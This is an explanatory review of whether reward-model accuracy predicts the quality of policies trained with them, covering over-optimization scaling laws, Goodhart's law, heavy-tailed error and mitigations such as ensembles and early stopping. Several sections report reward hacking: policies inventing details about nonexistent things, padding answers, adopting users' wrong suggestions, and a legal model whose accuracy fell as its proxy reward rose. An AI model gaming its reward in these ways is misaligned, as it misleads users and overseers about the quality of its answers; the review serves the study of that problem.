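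Lai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the reward models' reasoning. In their example, a user is upset after a bad presentation, and the better of two replies is the more sympathetic one. A reward model might correctly choose that reply, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the reward model's explanation matched it. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, RRM-32B gave an explanation that didn't match the reference for 59% of its correct verdicts, and Qwen3-14B did so for 40%.

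They then compared the usual way of training a reward model, which rewards every correct verdict, with their own method, R-Align, which rewards a correct verdict only if the reason also matches. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the usual training raised accuracy on *RewardBench 2* from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the resulting policy's average fell from 58.1 to 57.6. With R-Align, accuracy was 89.8% and the policy averaged 59.7. With 14-billion-parameter reward models, the policy averaged 59.1 before either kind of training, 59.4 after the usual training and 61.7 after R-Align.

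Across all of Lai and colleagues' reward models, accuracy on the three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the policy's average. The share of verdicts that were right for a matching reason had correlations of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. These figures depend heavily on RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues list full results for six of the policies, not including the one that collapsed. Over those six, matching reasons still predict the policy's average better than accuracy does, but by a much smaller margin, with correlations of about 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 compared with about 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65.

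The comparison is also partly circular. R-Align trains reward models to give reasons like Gemini's, and the test measures how often their reasons match Gemini's. If those reward models produce better policies, whatever the cause, the matching score will appear to predict policy quality. RRM-32B had no such training, so the large gap between it and Qwen3-14B is better evidence that reasons matter.

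### An inaccurate reward model that trained good policies

Personal preferences are a harder test, since both answers may be good and only one suits the user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 such pairs in *Personalized RewardBench*. In each pair, they generated one answer to satisfy a list of things a particular user wanted and the other to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but rated the first about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the second about 1.5.

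They used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They then had a larger Qwen model check the results against each user's list. The table averages their figures over three subject areas. Without a reward model, the policy scored 0.136.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
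| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The least accurate reward model, barely better than chance, gave the second-best result in both columns. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome is only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, but excluding that model raises it to 0.70 and 0.90.

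Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. It did better than two earlier personalized benchmarks, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, but a random ordering of six reward models reaches a correlation of 0.37 about a quarter of the time. They defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy has a narrow confidence interval, since it comes from roughly a thousand pairs in each subject area. Those intervals limit the error in each accuracy figure but don't make six outcomes any more informative about how accuracy relates to outcome.

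The PPO runs were also erratic. The policy trained with Skywork 8B scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, compared with 0.15 and 0.14 for the untrained policy. Ma and colleagues used a small policy and no KL penalty, so some of the differences between reward models may come from unstable training and not recur in another run.

### Judging format, accuracy and usefulness

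The studies so far compared reward models that differ in many ways at once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, changed only how the judge reported its verdicts. The tasks were open-ended questions in medicine and science, each with a list of weighted criteria. The judge decided how well an answer met each criterion, and the weighted total became the reward. The researchers trained two small Qwen policies with each of two judges and scored the resulting policies on four test sets, which gives 16 comparisons for each change in reporting format.

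Replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 produced a better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. Even if the comparisons were independent, ten or more wins would happen by chance about 23% of the time. The result is clearer for the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, whose ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Yet its ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested, measured against the combined verdicts of three larger models. The likely reason they still trained better policies is that fewer answers received exactly the same reward.

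The two accuracy figures are not quite comparable, however, because a rating can be partly right, unlike a true-or-false verdict. A rating of 6 counts as 90% right if the larger models' average is 7. A judge that correctly finds a criterion fully met but rates it 8 loses accuracy under this measure, even if it gives every good answer the same 8 and ranks the answers correctly. Many of the gains were also small. For example, one score rose from 0.158 to 0.164, although repeated runs of the weaker format varied by 0.014.

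Accuracy and usefulness changed in the same direction when Zhang and colleagues varied other parts of the format. Asking the judge to assess all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced a better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings and the best policy in 12 of 16. Their conclusion that judgment quality and usefulness "do not always align" is about right, though the two usually did align in these experiments.

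### How weak is the correlation?

Wen and colleagues describe their result as a "weak positive correlation", and the figures from other studies range from below zero to 0.87. The table compares the studies.

| Study | Reward models | Use | How the study measured quality | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 combinations | Best-of-1,280 | Another reward model | 0.75 |
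| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | About 0.71 with accuracy on votes; negative with *RewardBench* |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven task benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine task benchmarks | Positive at low scores, then flat; lower for mismatched lineages |
| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight task benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
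| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | A judge with the user's criteria | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | The same 6 | PPO | A judge with the user's criteria | 0.37 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 judges in several formats | Reinforcement learning | A larger judge with criteria | Mixed for ratings, positive for two other changes |

Correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 are not weak by most conventions. A developer who chose between two of Wen and colleagues' proxies by accuracy would pick the better one for PPO about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The word "weak" better describes their finding, from the same data, that proxies with almost the same accuracy can lead to quite different policies. People who quote only that description may take it to mean that accuracy is hardly worth measuring.

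The lower correlations come from very few reward models. With seven, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The higher figure from Frick and colleagues, 0.71 with nine reward models, is hardly more precise and is compatible with anything from about 0.1 to 0.9. Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations come from only ten reward models and ten policies for each method, so they give much less information than 90 separate experiments would. Only the best-of-16 test by Malik and colleagues is large enough to give a narrow range, roughly 0.82 to 0.91. That range understates the uncertainty, because many of the 113 reward models are variants that the same team trained.

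In studies this small, one or two reward models can greatly change the correlation. Removing InternLM2 1.8B raises one correlation from 0.37 to 0.90, and removing the two Athene models lowers another from 0.71 to 0.28. Such influence doesn't justify discarding a model. RRM-32B, for example, is a real reward model with excellent accuracy, and a developer could easily have chosen it. Its result shows that accuracy can be a very poor predictor of the trained policy, though it doesn't show how often this happens.

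A narrow range of accuracies also lowers a correlation, even if accuracy matters just as much. Suppose the correlation is r over a wide range of reward models, and a study includes only models whose accuracies have u times the original standard deviation. If the relation is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the study should find a correlation of

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.87 and u = 1/3, this is about 0.51. The reward models in Lai and colleagues' study all had accuracies between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so a low correlation there is compatible with a strong one over a wider range. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of the same data instead of flipping labels, the correlation for best-of-n was clearly lower than among reward models of different sizes, possibly because the models were so alike.

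The relevant correlation depends on the decision. Accuracy is useful for rejecting poor reward models when the candidates vary widely in accuracy. But the low correlation is the relevant one for a developer choosing among the top few models on a leaderboard, because their accuracies are close together. Restricted range can't explain the plateau in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, which covered a range of almost 19 points.

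On the other hand, the correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 may be too high for reward models in practice. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, the proxy and the simulated true reward are copies of one language model trained on mostly the same labels, so they probably share many errors. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to write long answers will look successful. Random label flips are also an unusually simple kind of error. Real reward models differ in their data, base models and biases, and a consistent bias may be much easier for a policy to exploit than random noise.

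Wen and colleagues ran one check with real, openly available reward models. They used each for best-of-32 and had GPT-4o grade the answers on the MT-Bench conversations. Higher RewardBench accuracy again went with better results, though models with similar accuracy again differed noticeably in their results. This supports the general pattern for best-of-n, but the check did not test PPO.

The training method is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. In both of the larger studies that tested best-of-n and PPO, accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results, as one would expect, since best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged. Ma and colleagues found the reverse, but with six reward models the difference between 0.26 and 0.37 means little. Frick and colleagues used a version of DPO in which all the scoring happens before training, so the reward model's role is closer to its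 role in best-of-n than in PPO. They warn that their results may not carry over to PPO, where over-optimization is a greater risk.

The policies in these training experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the studies trained only one policy per reward model. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the scatter comes from the reward models and how much from chance in training. If chance accounts for much of it, even the best measurement of a reward model could not predict the outcome of a single run very closely.

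## Training against an imperfect reward model

As training moves a policy towards higher scores, the reward model's most important errors may be on answers that hardly appear in its test data. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that equally accurate reward models can produce quite different policies.

### How a rare error becomes a common one

Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one kind of answer, such as a confident reply with invented references, and 0.1% of the policy's answers are like this. A test set of 1,000 answers would contain about one, so the mistake barely affects measured accuracy. A training run that samples 512 answers per step would produce one about every two steps. Each time, the policy gradient makes such answers more probable, so later batches contain more of them and reinforce them further. Their share grows roughly exponentially until they are common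 enough to raise the average score that an answer has to beat.

As with the refugee assignments, held-out error is the average size of the mistakes on past data. But the gap between proxy reward (the reward model's score) and true reward depends on the answers the policy gives now.

For example, suppose 89.9% of a policy's answers are ordinary, with a true reward of 0. Another 10% are good and worth 1, and 0.1% are flawed and worth −1. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives flawed ones a 3. Its mean absolute error on held-out answers is only 0.004, and it correctly orders 98.9% of pairs that contain two different kinds of answer. The table shows the best policy for this reward model as the weight β on the KL penalty falls.

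| β | Good answers | Flawed answers | Proxy reward | True reward | Average error on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 30.0% | 5.2% | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 36.2% | 19.8% | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 10.9% | 85.6% | 2.68 | −0.75 | 3.42 |

True reward rises at first because good answers start out 100 times as common as flawed ones. But flawed answers score 2 points higher, which multiplies the ratio of flawed to good answers by exp(2/β). That factor is about 7 when β is 1 and about 790 when β is 0.3. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that the harm from an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In a similar example with five possible answers, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates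 that true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40.

### Low error with high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) uses the term error-regret mismatch for cases where a reward model has low error on its data distribution but optimizing it produces a policy with high regret. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. For a single prompt, this is because an average error of ε means that no answer's score is off by more than ε/D_min, where D_min is the lowest probability of any possible answer in the test data. Choosing the highest-scoring answer therefore has a regret of at most 2ε/D_min.

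In the example above, D_min is 0.001, so guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require an average error below 0.00005. A language model can give so many different answers that the rarest has a tiny probability, so no realistic reward model could be accurate enough to guarantee this.

The guarantee also depends on choosing the error level to suit the data distribution. A developer usually has a reward model with some known error and wants to know whether it is safe to optimize. Fluri and colleagues show that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions allow high regret. If a bad answer has probability p in the test data, a reward model can overrate it by ε/p without exceeding an average error of ε. Their result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a reward model.

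They prove that similar problems remain when training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the penalty has weight β, an answer that starts with probability p must score about β × log(1/p) above the others to make up more than half of the policy's output. With β = 0.1, the required lead is 0.69 for an answer with a starting probability of one in a thousand, and 1.38 for one in a million. If the lead is a reward model error, it adds 0.00069 to the held-out error in the first case and 0.0000014 in the second. An answer that is 1,000 times rarer therefore needs only twice the overrating to overcome the penalty, but adds about 500 times less to the held-out error. A large enough β would still keep the policy close to its starting point, but it would also prevent most improvement.

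### Scaling laws for over-optimization

Over-optimization is the stage of training when proxy reward keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure it systematically. Human labels were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

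If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward gained was close to

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n,
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α measures how much true reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly those gains shrink. With best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope becomes infinite there.

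β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, so a larger proxy helped almost entirely by slowing the erosion of true reward. More training data also led to higher true reward and less over-optimization, but α and β did not vary regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

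Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits win rates under methods such as DPO. However, a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain.

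Gao and colleagues also suggested, on weak evidence, that two reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give reason to doubt this. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy was almost identical within each group, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less. Yet on two of the tasks, reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers in best-of-16 more than half the time. They disagreed more when a policy was trained on one of them.

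### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have asked how much true improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

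where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The budget K limits how selective the policy can be. The data impose the other limit, because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the highest of many normal variables grows only like the square root of the logarithm of their number. If p is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 24%. A larger KL budget is useless once it exceeds the logarithm.

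To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained much smaller proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward reached by best-of-n grew almost linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and one in log M explained 99.0%, so the result is much stronger evidence of slow growth than of the exact square root. They also reweighted sampled answers to imitate reinforcement learning, but didn't train a policy.

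The theory explains why true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proof uses the expected true reward given the data as its proxy. This proxy already includes the right amount of shrinkage, so optimizing it never lowers true reward on average, which is not guaranteed for real reward models.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against Qwen and Llama reward models with the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%. They used the average of two larger reward models as the true reward. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in true reward. True reward mostly levelled off, and it dropped at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak.

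Behaviour changed in large ways that the average doesn't show. The researchers asked the policies ordinary factual questions and questions about nonexistent studies, laws and companies.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
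| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, while the Llama one gave higher scores to replies that explained how to look up the answer. Neither checked whether the replies were true. The policies often invented details before training, so the larger effect of training was the refusal to answer. The policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

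True performance can also collapse. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward climbed during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, when the recorded KL divergence was only 0.007. If that figure is an average per token, as is common in this kind of training, the divergence over a whole answer was far larger. A developer who set a KL limit without checking whether it was measured per token or per answer could easily allow too much drift.

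### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Over-optimization is an example of Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use their classification.

- Regressional: the proxy is the true goal plus noise, so selecting high scores partly selects noise. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone gets tall players, but not the best ones. The optimizer's curse belongs here.
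- Extremal: the proxy works over the usual range and fails outside it. If longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping.
- Causal: the proxy uses a feature that goes with quality without producing it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- Adversarial: someone manipulates the proxy on purpose, like a student who cheats in an exam. A capable policy could in principle do the same to a reward model.

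Regressional errors alone would not explain the falling curves, because in the normal model of best-of-n, true reward still rises steadily with proxy reward, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore link α to regressional effects and attribute most of the decline, and so most of β, to extremal ones. They considered their models too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that the scaling laws might break down once models become capable of it.

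### Heavy-tailed error

Whether optimization remains useful also depends on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. A normal distribution has light tails, while a power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ has heavy tails.

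"Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024) proves that if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is itself light-tailed and has no upper bound, then the true reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The paper also proves that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but almost no gain in true reward. Kwa et al. call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

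The construction leaves most answers unchanged and makes extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose a fraction 10/t of a policy's answers have errors above t. The average error is then more than 10 for any t, but the KL divergence depends on how rare those answers were originally.

| Threshold t | Share of answers affected | KL divergence, power-law error | KL divergence, exponential error |
|---|---|---|---|
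| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

In the last row, 99.99% of the answers come from the original distribution, so their quality hasn't improved. With power-law error, the change adds very little to the KL penalty. With exponential error, the penalty is about as large for a few huge errors as for more frequent smaller ones.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence would also grow as the penalty weakens, which could still allow true reward to rise. Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but can introduce errors if some answers really are far more valuable than others.

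"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. A search for high-scoring strings of text also found no sign of heavy tails. Using the best string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. These tests suggest light tails, but they covered two fairly small reward models and a tiny part of the space of possible answers.

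### Error that depends on quality

If tails are light, the theorem predicts that optimization should keep helping, but true reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and true reward aren't independent. Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence of dependence. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion received about the same proxy reward as other answers, but their true reward was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower, so the reward models overrated them more than the others.

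Dependence can stop progress even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact except when true reward is between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with an error of 9 than from an answer truly worth 10. As selection becomes stricter, almost every selected answer is therefore mediocre, and the average true reward approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the mediocre range, better answers need smaller errors to reach the threshold, so the limit is 1.)

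Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two kinds of dependence. If true reward and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average true reward among answers that score above a high threshold m is about

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

They assume that true reward varies more than the error (a > b), which makes this positive. Otherwise it can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers true reward by 0.25. But a + c is also the covariance between proxy and true reward, so this proxy would have done worse than chance on a held-out test. In the jointly normal case, a proxy that works for typical answers also works for extreme ones. True reward can rise and then fall only if its relationship to the proxy changes at high scores, and a test on typical answers can't reveal that change.

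Their second example has heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when true reward is lower. With one choice of parameters, true reward averages 1 overall but only about 0.0025 among answers that score above 20. This is a strong Goodhart's law in the terminology of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), meaning that over-optimization does harm, whereas under a weak one it is merely useless. Surprisingly, a somewhat lighter tail makes true reward fall faster in this example, so we need to know how the error depends on quality as well as how heavy its tail is.

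### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before true reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. True reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty made it stop moving sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran many experiments in small artificial environments, such as grid worlds, with proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimizing the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They explain this geometrically. A policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the achievable frequencies form a many-sided solid. Optimization moves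 the policy through the solid until it reaches a face, then along that face. The first direction can increase both rewards, while the second increases the proxy but lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. Any such guarantee must assume a limit on how much the two rewards disagree, which a developer rarely knows. If the developer sets the limit cautiously, training stops while true reward is still rising. Developers can instead monitor quality with a separate test, as long as the policy isn't also learning to exploit it. For the legal-reasoning model, 84 questions were enough to show a decline within the first tenth of training.

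### Ensembles and pessimistic estimates

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers they disagree on. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose four of five reward models give a flawed answer 0 and one gives it 3. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is 0, and the penalized mean with λ = 0.5 is −0.12. If all five give it 3, all three methods return 3.

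The reward models differed only in their random seeds and learned from labels produced by a larger model. In some experiments, a quarter of the labels were flipped. With best-of-n, using the minimum or the penalized mean of their scores prevented over-optimization. The final true reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when no labels were flipped, and about 75% higher when a quarter were. With PPO, both methods reduced over-optimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

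Eisenstein and colleagues found in experiments with human preference data that ensembles outperformed single reward models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds. The ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because their members shared some errors. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the minimum of the scores from a Qwen and a Llama reward model, and judges preferred it to the original policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a single reward model. A length penalty reduced this to 60.4%. Their experiments used only two reward models and two runs for each remedy, so they are limited evidence against ensembles in general, but they show that reward models from different families can still share errors.

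A pessimistic method can also lower its trust in answers simply because they were rare. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that best-of-n can get worse as n grows, and proposes an alternative based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π, π₀) = the sum over answers y of (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y).

Raising an answer's share of the output from 10% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.51 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.8. If the answer starts at 0.1% instead, the KL divergence is 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 249, so the chi-squared penalty is about 140 times as large, while the KL penalty is only about five times as large. The proposed method doesn't deteriorate with more samples, in theory or in the paper's experiments. However, the penalty discourages a rare answer just as much when that answer is excellent.

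### Refreshing the reward model

A developer can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model, so that the test data catch up with the policy. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the gain in true reward becomes

d × (α − β × log d + β × log k).

Refreshing thus adds β × d × log k. The second round adds 0.69 × β × d and the fourth only 0.29 × β × d, so the formula predicts diminishing returns. Under the formula, refreshing leaves α unchanged, so it would not remove the regressional part of the error.

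*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models, using a larger reward model as the true reward. In the first round, true reward fell below zero at high KL divergences. By the fourth round it stayed positive, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimization remained. Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, because policies that had over-optimized were hard to repair even with a better reward model.

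New labels don't help for long if the reward model is easy to exploit. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. Each update brought the reward model's scores back into agreement with the expert's, but the policy always over-optimized again within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more robust, so the kind of feedback can matter as well as how recent it is.

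Wang and colleagues checked a random share of answers during training. For each checked answer, they replaced the proxy reward with the true reward and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by too much. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Checking 20% of answers raised the win rate against the original policy from 66.6% to 71.4%, while checking 2% raised it only to 67.2%. The gain at 2% may have been smaller because rare, large penalties let a few answers dominate an update. Checking answers on which two reward models disagreed raised the win rate to 73.1%, with less than half as many checks as in the 20% condition.

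These checks used large reward models as the source of truth. Checking 20% of the answers, at 512 answers per step for 600 steps, requires about 61,000 judgments, which would be expensive if people had to make them.

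## Metrics that could replace held-out accuracy

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy mainly to decide whether to train with it, so a replacement metric should lead to better choices. The natural test is to choose a reward model using the metric and measure how much worse the resulting policy is than the best policy any candidate reward model would have produced.

### Selection regret

Suppose training with reward model i would raise the policy's true reward by G(i), and the developer picks c, the reward model with the highest score on some metric. Then

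selection regret = (G(best) − G(c)) / G(best).

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) report this as a percentage in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Zero means the developer made the best choice, 100% means training achieved nothing, and anything above 100% means training made the policy worse.

A metric can correlate well with policy quality and still lead to a poor choice. The table shows how two metrics might rank five reward models.

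| Reward model | Gain in true reward | Place on metric 1 | Place on metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 2 |

Metric 1 has a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with the gains, and metric 2 has a correlation of zero. But a developer who uses metric 1 picks C, which has a regret of 50%, while one who uses metric 2 picks A, which has zero regret. Metric 1 is worse than chance for this decision, since picking at random would give an average regret of 42%.

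Metric 2 may have ranked A first by chance, since a random ranking does so one time in five. If A's licence ruled it out, a developer using metric 2 would pick E, with a regret of 75%, compared with 38% for metric 1. For a choice between two reward models drawn at random from the five, the average loss is 0.8 points with metric 1 and 1.9 with metric 2. Selection regret on a single list is therefore noisy, and a fair comparison averages it over many lists and policies.

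Real results can differ just as much. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy correlated only weakly with PPO results, but the most accurate reward model produced the best policy, so the selection regret was zero. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, choosing the reward model that best ranked whole language models would have led to a regret of 113%, because Arena voters rated the resulting policy slightly below its starting point.

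### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy treats every misordered pair as equally bad. Shang and colleagues asked which mistakes actually affect policy gradient training. They analysed a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. If answers also share no features, the logit of answer y (the number that the policy converts into a probability) changes at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. The average never falls during this idealized training, so an answer that starts below it stays below, and training keeps pushing it down.

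Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt average 0.5, and a test pair has a better answer that scores 0.2 and a worse one that scores 0.4. The order is wrong, but training would discourage both answers, so the mistake does little harm unless the better answer is among the best available. Harm-aware accuracy counts such items as passes. An item passes if

highest score of any rejected answer < max(score of the preferred answer, r̄).

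Some reward errors help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, another that the policy was initially more likely to give had 0.8, and all the others had −1. Training on these true rewards moved the policy to the 0.8 answer, where it stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored that answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

The metric needs ordinary preference data plus samples from the policy to estimate r̄. Sampling takes little compute compared with a training run, and the developer can reuse the samples for every reward model. However, the result applies only to that policy.

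To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models, with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each of 13 reward models, for 156 runs in total. Another reward model served as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the gain in true reward, and it usually gave a lower selection regret. The trends were similar with other prompts, a different true reward and a GPT judge. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, so it is hard to say how much better the new metric is.

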